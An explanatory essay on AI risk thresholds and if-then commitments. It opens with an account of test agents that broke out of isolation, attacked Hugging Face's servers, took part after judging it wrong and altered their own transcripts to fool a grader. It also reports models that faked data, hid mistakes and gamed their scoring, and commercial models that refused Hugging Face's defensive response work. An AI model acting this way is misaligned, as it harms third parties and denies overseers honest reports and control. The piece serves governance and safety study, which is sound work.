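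OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the cheating could have ended there. But agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them therefore tried to make their cheating look legitimate, and some searched Hugging Face for records of earlier tests that might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to read private files and then run commands on its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

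Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway. One agent stopped because of such a concern but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. Agents also altered the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, apparently to deceive the automated grader rather than people. The alterations investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

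Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, after about two and a half days of activity inside its systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 17,613 actions in the whole recovered campaign. The agents had run code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

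Most of the agents on the board had already stopped on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process shut them down. Others kept working against OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

Agents had been leaving messages in the software store since May, and one OpenAI team had seen some of this activity late that month. When the store broke down on 4 July, the people who handled the outage did not know what the messages meant. They rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and testing resumed. OpenAI already had a program that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not using it on these tests. The company later calculated that the program's current version would have alerted security staff more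 than a day before the break-in.

### Why observers disagree about the incident

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Others saw a failure of ordinary computer security. Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of LangGuard AI, considered the agents' access to the shared store entirely unnecessary, according to The Stack. Anthropic's models had also escaped a test environment. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on operational mistakes and impossible tasks.

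OpenAI's later experiments partly support the security reading. When it ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The danger therefore depends heavily on safeguards. But OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and thought it was secure, yet the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, especially if one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others within hours.

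In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander addresses two other doubts. One is that OpenAI exaggerated the event to advertise its models. He replies that the incident made OpenAI pause training, and that a company would hardly invent an incident with that effect. Since he wrote this in July, the outside investigation has made the theory even less likely.

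The other doubt, which Alexander attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, is that people should worry less because the attack did little harm. Alexander compares this to deciding that a cancer is mild because the first symptom is a cough. His analogy assumes that the danger will grow, which critics dispute. Still, the agents were trying to pass a test, and causing damage would not have helped them. The small losses are therefore weak evidence about how much harm agents could do if they had another goal or a human attacker directed them. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

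Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, promoted a different lesson. Leading commercial models had refused to help his company respond because their safeguards misclassified its defensive work as an attack, so the company used a Chinese model with public weights. Delangue shared commentary that credited this model with fighting off the attack. Alexander objects that the model only analysed the records afterwards. The refusals are still a real drawback of safeguards, and in this case they affected the victim of the attack.

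The two reports differ on what drove the agents. OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary driver, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they warn that they could not rule out that one of the models involved had misled them about the incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face have their own records of the basic sequence of events, so it does not depend on that analysis alone.

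The incident matters for precaution mostly as evidence that loss-of-control scenarios are plausible. Agents escaped isolation, pooled their work, ignored limits they had recognised and tampered with records, all of which are steps in those scenarios. Other steps were missing, as the agents showed no lasting plan beyond their tests and most stopped when an outside process ended their runs.

### Later disclosures and counts of incidents

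On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of what the industry calls misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer neither authorised nor wanted. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) lists attempts to hide mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission. A week later, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the Australian government had revealed another case. In June an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files.

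Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's list had grown to 19 incidents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June. The four latest additions included an agent that bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data, and one that paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online. OpenAI did not discover three of these four until August or September, so a low count for recent months may only mean that nobody has looked closely yet.

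One of the 19 cases involved an AI grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports about its own findings. Graders matter because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In an essay that Forlini quotes, Yoshua Bengio argues that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded cheating that the scoring program missed. OpenAI's own review fits this explanation. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, agents became increasingly likely to search their environment for hidden files and to communicate without permission. If Bengio is right, more training of the same kind makes a model both more capable and more likely to cheat.

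The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. According to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 180,000 AI transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 incidents of scheming, with a 4.9-fold rise over the six months.

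That rise does not mean that models became 4.9 times as likely to scheme, because people were also using more agents and may have become keener to post about bad behaviour. If the use of agents had grown fivefold over the same period, the rise would be consistent with no change in how often each agent misbehaved. Even then, society would face about five times as many incidents, and total harm depends on the number of incidents as well as the rate.

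Disclosure in the United States remains mostly voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the country's existing transparency laws would not cover these events. The evidence may also become less informative. The outside investigators learned what the agents were doing largely by reading their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

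### Why a passed test reassures less than it seems

A model may not show a dangerous capability in a test because it lacks the capability or because the testers did not bring it out. Elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, takes time, good tools and plenty of computing power. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from agents that used an extraordinary amount of reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. Someone who tested one agent for an hour would have missed most of this.

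A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues found that models were getting better at telling the two apart. When a model identifies a situation as a likely test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although this does not mean that the model is cheating.

The table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) have a dangerous capability. It compares a test that catches 80% of the dangerous models with one that catches only 40%. Both tests wrongly flag 10% of the 950 safe models. A model fails if the test flags it as dangerous.

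| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 40 | 20 |
| Safe models that fail | 95 | 95 |
| **Chance of danger after a fail** | 40 / 135 = 30% | 20 / 115 = 17% |
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 30 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| **Chance of danger after a pass** | 10 / 865 = 1.2% | 30 / 885 = 3.4% |

A pass on the better test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%, while a pass on the weaker test lowers it only to about 3.4%, even though the two results look the same when reported. Even with the better test, seven in ten of the models that fail are safe. A 30% chance of a dangerous capability may still justify a precaution, but a government that acts on it should expect many false alarms.

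After a model passes the test, the odds that it is dangerous equal the odds beforehand multiplied by (1 − s) / (1 − f), where s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches and f is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. In this example f is 10%, so if s also falls to 10%, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If dangerous models recognise the test so well that s drops below 10%, a pass is evidence that the model is dangerous.

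Nobody knows s for a new frontier model. To measure it, testers would need a set of models already known to be dangerous, and they would have to assume that the new model is no better at hiding its abilities than those models were.

Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. Two independent passes on the 80% test would bring the chance of danger down to about 0.26%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise a similar one, and testers who ask for too little the first time may do so again. If the errors repeat in this way, the chance stays close to 1.2% after a second pass.

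## Turning evidence into triggers for action

A company that has spent a year building a model has a strong incentive to judge its test results acceptable. A trigger removes much of that temptation because the company or a government sets the condition for action before the results come in. The condition can be based on the computing power used in training, the model's abilities, the harm it will probably cause, or harm that has already happened.

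| Trigger | What it measures | When it can fire | How a developer can dodge it | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computation used in training | Before training starts | Build on existing models, or spend the computation after training | Misses small dangerous models, catches large harmless ones |
| Capability threshold | Performance in tests | During or after training | Test half-heartedly | Misses hidden abilities, ignores who has access |
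| Risk threshold | Estimated likelihood and size of harm | Before release | Pick favourable assumptions | The estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more |
| Incident trigger | Harm, or a near miss | After the event | Avoid looking, or keep quiet | Comes too late for irreversible harm |

### What each trigger misses

Compute thresholds trigger action earliest because developers plan the size of a training run in advance. Several laws use them, but the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough indicator of how dangerous it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry paper, accepts them only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

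Limits on training compute are also easy to get around. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under the limit. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. None of the rules the paper compares imposes a duty based on computation after training. This gap is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July owed much of their success to an extraordinary amount of reasoning.

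Some proposals replace the fixed number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier as every general-purpose system whose performance is at most a year behind the best. That limit never goes out of date, but a dangerous model would no longer be covered once it fell more than a year behind. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) multiplies training compute by a score for autonomy and a score for reach, each between 0 and 1. Multiplication alone would give a result close to zero for any model that nobody outside the company uses, however capable it was, such as the OpenAI research model behind most of the July attack. The proposal therefore gives every model above a certain capability a minimum score for reach.

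Capability thresholds are closer to the harm, and companies use them more than any other kind. Their usual weakness is vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic's framework gave a number only for its AI research threshold and did not explain how the company would measure it.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a more exact trigger for cyberattacks. They test models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, and the trigger is met when a model's rate of complete takeovers is statistically distinguishable from zero. They wanted to avoid relying on one lucky run, but the statistical interval they chose excludes zero after a single success, so one takeover in ten attempts would be enough. They also fix the amount of text a model may generate at 100 million tokens (word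 fragments), because models succeed more often the longer they work. Otherwise, a developer could stay below the trigger by cutting each attempt short.

Even an exact trigger can fire with almost no warning. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed none of its ten attempts. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two. GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's threshold, but Mythos Preview, the stronger model, crossed none because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

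An incident trigger does not require a forecast, and it works better if it covers near misses as well as harm. For instance, a rule that halts testing whenever isolated agents exchange messages might have stopped OpenAI's tests in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But the rule would have worked only if the staff who noticed the messages had recognised what they were.

### Why risk estimates should inform the trigger

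A risk threshold directly sets how much harm is acceptable. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the usual approach is to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

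*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a limit on harm as the most principled kind of trigger. Computation and capability matter only because they can lead to harm, so a limit on either may restrict a harmless model. A limit on harm can also measure cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps a company spend its safety budget where it does the most good. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper safeguards.

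They would still not base any decision on a risk threshold alone, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit would also encourage developers to produce low estimates. For example, a developer could divide one risk into ten scenarios, keep each just below the limit, and take on almost ten times the intended risk.

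Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A regulator or company first chooses an acceptable level of risk. It then works out how a capability could lead to harm, and finds the level of capability at which the expected harm would exceed that limit. The company relies mainly on this capability threshold when it makes decisions about a model.

Suppose a government accepts at most ten expected deaths a year from a certain kind of attack. If there are 20 attempts a year and a successful one kills 50 people, the chance of success per attempt must stay at or below 10 / (20 × 50), or 1%. Testers then look for the test score at which a model would raise an attacker's chances to 1%, and that score becomes the trigger. If there are really 200 attempts a year, the limit should have been 0.1%, and the trigger is far too high.

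A rough estimate of harm can be good enough to act on if it is far from the threshold for action. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if open to the public, would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm from cyberattacks. They compare this with a threshold of $1 billion, taken from a Californian law that applies it to single incidents. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and they count no benefit to defenders. But the total could be ten times too high and still be well above the threshold. For a model open only to vetted customers, the result is close enough to the threshold that different assumptions can put it on the other side.

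They could not produce a usable estimate for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there are no success rates to start from, and experts can only guess how a hypothetical attacker would fare.

Even with better data, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept and what baseline to measure it against. Depending on the industry and country, regulators accept accidents that kill 1,000 people at rates from one in a million per year down to one in 100 billion per year, so copying another industry does not settle what is acceptable for AI. If companies count only the risk they add to what competitors are expected to release, each can justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others.

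### An if-then commitment, step by step

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through what should happen once a model reaches a capability threshold. His example, in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model of this kind would give the expertise to anyone with access. The commitment works as follows:

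1. The developer or regulator describes the capability. In this case, the model can advise someone who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. With its advice, that person would have a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests over 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
2. The commitment lists the safeguards that such a model requires. The developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights.
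3. If the developer cannot provide those safeguards, it may not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.
4. Testers find out how close the model is. Besides laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins, they might have a human expert coach novices by text chat and later put the same questions to the model.
5. A separate team attacks the safeguards and approves them only if it fails to get through.

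People who disagree about how soon AI models will become dangerous can still agree to safeguards that take effect when tests show the danger has arrived. Those who expect dangerous models next year can expect the safeguards to start then, while those who think such models will never arrive are agreeing to little more than testing.

The approach suits catastrophes that people can prevent in advance. Karnofsky thought harms that build up from many small incidents may be better handled by watching for them and reacting. He also did not expect voluntary commitments to hold back companies racing for large profits, and wanted regulation in the long run. In the meantime, he suggested, a company could reserve the right to drop its commitment if a rival that had made no such commitment came close to building a more capable model. This protects careful companies from falling behind, but it also releases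 them from the commitment when competition makes skipping safeguards most tempting.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later joined Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that Karnofsky now considers the company's earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

### Tripwires and limit evaluations

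Karnofsky calls the capability that sets off the commitment a "tripwire". In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he looks for capabilities that might emerge soon and that carry at least a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to prepare, because a company can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. The ability to commit fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably strengthen their defences after the early losses. His six candidates are help with basic chemical or biological weapons, help with advanced ones, state-level cyber operations, rapid discovery of software flaws, cheap mass persuasion and automated AI research.

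He pairs each tripwire with a "limit evaluation", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For the weapons adviser, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. For cyber operations, moderately skilled experts would use the model to attack consenting organisations and try to match what the best intelligence services have achieved.

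Limit evaluations are too expensive to run on every model, but developers can first use cheaper tests for skills that the limit evaluation requires. If a model lacks one of these skills, it would also fail the limit evaluation, so developers don't need to run that evaluation. A model that does well on the limit evaluation may still be unable to cause a catastrophe outside the laboratory, but no practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky would then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and would put the costly safeguards in place.

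This reasoning requires that the cheap test measures something an attacker needs, that testers draw out the model's full ability, and that a limit evaluation exists. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers every stage of an attack, is still difficult for leading models, and has been validated by independent experts. The closest alternative is Anthropic's own trials with human participants, which outsiders cannot repeat. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.5 improved people's scores 1.97-fold, just under the company's warning level of 2. The sample was small and the result came without a confidence interval, so it could easily have been above 2.

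### Precursor capabilities

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants triggers that take effect earlier. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. The proposal builds on *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), which takes the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers draw event trees to trace how one failure leads to the next until there is an accident. The precursors to a model surviving on its own might include acquiring money or computing power and keeping extra copies of itself running.

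The developer would group these skills into zones by how close they are to the danger. It would report each skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as a model showed it, before releasing that model. The institutes would warn one another and guard information about skills in the zones nearest the danger more closely. The developer could also attach a safeguard to each zone, so that its duties grew gradually.

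Some precursors matter much more than others. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack well, a 2% chance of then producing the weapon, and a 10% chance of then releasing it effectively. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A model that made good planning certain would raise this only to 0.2%. If it also raised the chance of production to 40%, the overall chance would be 4%.

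In practice, models have acquired relevant knowledge before other dangerous capabilities. On a test of practical virology, GPT-5.5 scored about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. Anterola and colleagues consider expert-level scores of this kind a precondition for a trigger, and would set the trigger at the point where a model helps with the stages that still stop attackers. A developer that raised an alarm at every precursor would already have raised several, and its staff might start to ignore them. The barriers can also change, since laboratory automation may allow models to do work that now requires manual skill.

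### How far below the danger to set the trigger

A developer can also get early warning by setting the trigger at a lower level of the dangerous ability itself. The right level depends on how fast the ability grows and how long a response takes.

Suppose an ability doubles every *d* months. If the trigger fires at level *L*, the ability reaches *L* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. A response that takes *r* months must finish before the ability reaches the danger level *D*. In the tightest acceptable case, the response finishes just as the danger arrives, so *L* × 2^(*r*/*d*) = *D*. Rearranged, this gives the safety margin:

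**trigger level = danger level / 2^(response time / doubling time)**

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose, for example, that danger begins at a horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every 4 months and a response takes 12 months, the horizon will double three times during the response, an eightfold rise. The trigger should therefore be set at 160 / 8 = 20 hours.

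Building safeguards is only part of the response time. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, lists separate times for a protection system to detect a fault, evaluate it, send a signal and act, and for the machine to reach a safe state. For AI, the twelve months might consist of three months between tests, one to interpret the results, two for a government to decide, and six to build the safeguards. If the developer had built the safeguards in advance, the response would take six months and the trigger could rise to about 57 hours, so the precaution would have to cover fewer models.

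A trigger at 20 hours is right only if the horizon doubles every four months. The table shows what happens if it does not.

| True doubling time | Where the trigger belonged | Time from 20 hours to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 hours | 6 months |
| 3 months | 10 hours | 9 months |
| 4 months | 20 hours | 12 months |
| 6 months | 40 hours | 18 months |

Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, safeguards take 12 months to prepare, and the horizon is expected to double every four months. Preparation then has to start when the horizon reaches 20 hours. If the horizon instead doubles every three months, models become dangerous three months before the safeguards are ready, and by the time they are ready the horizon has reached 320 hours. If it doubles every six months, the safeguards are ready six months early. An error in the doubling time can move the trigger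 further than a proportionally equal error in the danger level, because the trigger depends exponentially on the doubling time. Halving the danger level lowers the trigger from 20 hours to 10, while halving the doubling time lowers it to 2.5.

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time will shrink after someone has set the trigger. Anterola and colleagues propose a separate trigger for when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, would not set it off. The three-month wait is a problem because a time horizon growing five times faster would double about every 24 days and grow more than thirteenfold before the trigger fired. A 12-hour horizon would reach about 160 hours in that time.

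The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas new models bring jumps like the one from zero takeovers to six in ten. A developer can compensate by holding a new model back until safeguards are ready. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that capabilities arriving faster than people can respond do not prove that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may cover them or the developer may delay deployment. But delaying a release does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company.

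### Who has to prove what

Every trigger also needs a rule for doubtful results. Suppose a law restricts a model only if a regulator shows that it is more likely than not to be dangerous. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, one that failed the better test had only a 30% chance of being dangerous, so the developer could release it. Now suppose the developer must instead show that the chance of danger is below 1%. A model that passed the same test had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, so it would stay restricted. With this test, the burden of proof determines whether a model is restricted, regardless of its result.

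It is also harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. A single successful takeover of the simulated network proves that the model can do it, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. A model may also fail because the testers used it badly. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, so a workable rule has to set an acceptable level of doubt.

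Some companies have taken a position between the two rules. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out biological uplift. These developers acted without proof of danger, but they also decided for themselves whether their doubts justified acting.

Other industries require the developer to persuade someone else that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer does this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and a developer should maintain one from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

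*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent each one, specifies how it will run the tests, and explains how the results support the claim that the risk is acceptable. A reviewer can then challenge specific steps in the argument. For example, the list may omit a kind of attack, or a task may be harder than the real attack it represents, so a model's failure on the task would be weak evidence that it cannot carry out the attack.

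*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that this argument from inability will stop working as models improve. The developer must then argue that a capable model will not cause unacceptable harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) names three further kinds of argument: control, where safeguards would stop the model from causing a catastrophe; trustworthiness, where the model would behave well even if it could do harm; and deference, where people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. All three are harder to test than inability. For instance, a reviewer of a control argument has to consider what the model would do if it were trying to defeat the safeguards.

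The burden of proof can shift to the developer as a model becomes more capable. A weak model that fails an easy test poses little danger, so demanding a full safety case for it would waste effort. Once a model does well on a limit evaluation, the developer should have to show that its safeguards work. The developer has the model, data and staff to make that case, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable answer, so someone else should judge the case.

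### Where experts agree and disagree

Independent checking was also the most popular idea in the largest survey on the subject in this literature. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people, mostly from a network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation; 166 took part and 116 finished. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

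Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting only AI companies set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting only governments do so (−0.42).

The survey respondents' views on risk thresholds resemble Koessler and colleagues' position. On average, respondents agreed that such thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), but they averaged exactly 0 on whether crossing one should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release. The similarity supports that position less than it seems to, because Schuett co-wrote both papers and the survey took several of its definitions from the earlier paper.

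Respondents disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute (average 0.28). Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79). The two groups were similarly divided over separate thresholds for models with public weights (−0.42 against 0.52). Companies would bear the cost of both measures, which may explain some of the difference, but their staff also know best how easily a developer can get around a compute limit.

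The next-largest disagreement was over whether capability thresholds should determine if development pauses, where agreement averaged 0.50. Average agreement was higher, at 0.83, when the statement specified that the company had crossed a threshold and could not provide adequate safeguards, and it was 1.27 for "red lines", meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. People seem more willing to accept a pause when they know what would cause it, which gives some support to the if-then form.

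The survey predates every model of 2025 and 2026. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. Some participants questioned this anyway because they doubted that anyone could measure the risks well enough.

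## What companies did when their own thresholds were reached

Anthropic published the first company policy built on capability thresholds in September 2023, and since then both Anthropic and OpenAI have had models that came close to their thresholds. Their responses are the best available evidence of whether companies act on thresholds they set in advance once doing so becomes expensive. This evidence is limited because it covers only two companies and comes mostly from their own documents, so it would miss a company that crossed a threshold without disclosing it.

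### What the policies share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve company policies published by December 2025. Twenty companies had promised one at the Seoul summit or afterwards. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models and let the company revise the policy later, but only nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only six companies give conditions for both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

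The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but companies define them differently. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline does not change as other models are released. Meta considers whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could argue that a model does not meet the threshold because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Of two equally capable models from different companies, one could therefore reach its company's threshold while the other does not.

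### Claude Opus 4: a danger nobody could rule out

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting model weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 was meant for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

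When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it had not determined whether the model crossed this threshold, but test results had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule that out. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company applied ASL-3 and reserved the right to relax it if further tests were reassuring. Uncertainty was enough to trigger ASL-3 because, since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold.

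Anthropic added classifiers that screen questions and answers for weapons-related content, and paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need almost 28 hours to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun this work before any model needed it, which meant that much of the time needed to put the protections in place had passed before they were triggered.

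On 14 May Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing the model weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risk in question. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both may be true, but an outsider cannot tell how much this practical difficulty influenced Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

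Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak without a similar policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, which also helped get busy departments to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. A critic who replied to Karnofsky's post estimated that someone could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, which would barely inconvenience a person serious about building a weapon. The critic admitted they had spent only about five hours on the question.

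It is also unclear whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

### ChatGPT Agent: small steps that add up

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and requires adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent had reached that level, but OpenAI applied the rating because earlier models had been close to it and this one was slightly better. A company that compares each model only with the previous one can cross a threshold through a series of small improvements.

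The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, set ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature thoroughly. ChatGPT Agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. ChatGPT Agent was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, although all of them beat the average human score. Experts expected it to be particularly useful to graduate students with laboratory experience, but also found that it made mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

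OpenAI also gave people without a background in biology quizzes about making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin.

| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT Agent | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI concluded that the model had no large effect on scores. It had designed the study to detect only large effects, so it could have missed a modest one. Participants also used a version of the product that already had safeguards, while the rating was about what the model could do without them. The scores are therefore little evidence of what the rating measured, and they do not show that it was a false alarm.

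OpenAI's safeguards included training the model to refuse, two automated monitors, and bans for suspicious users. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the more thorough monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many kinds of dangerous questions, and OpenAI fixed all seven.

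*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for taking precautions without definitive evidence. A critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, says that OpenAI did not disclose whether it had met its own "High" standard for securing the model's weights, and that the standard is too vague for outsiders to check. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.

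In both cases, the threshold required safeguards that the company could provide while still selling the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview: held back without a trigger

Anthropic made a much more restrictive decision in 2026, although no threshold required it. On 7 April the company published a system card describing Claude Mythos Preview's tests and safeguards, but did not put the model on general sale. Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. This was the model that took over a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts.

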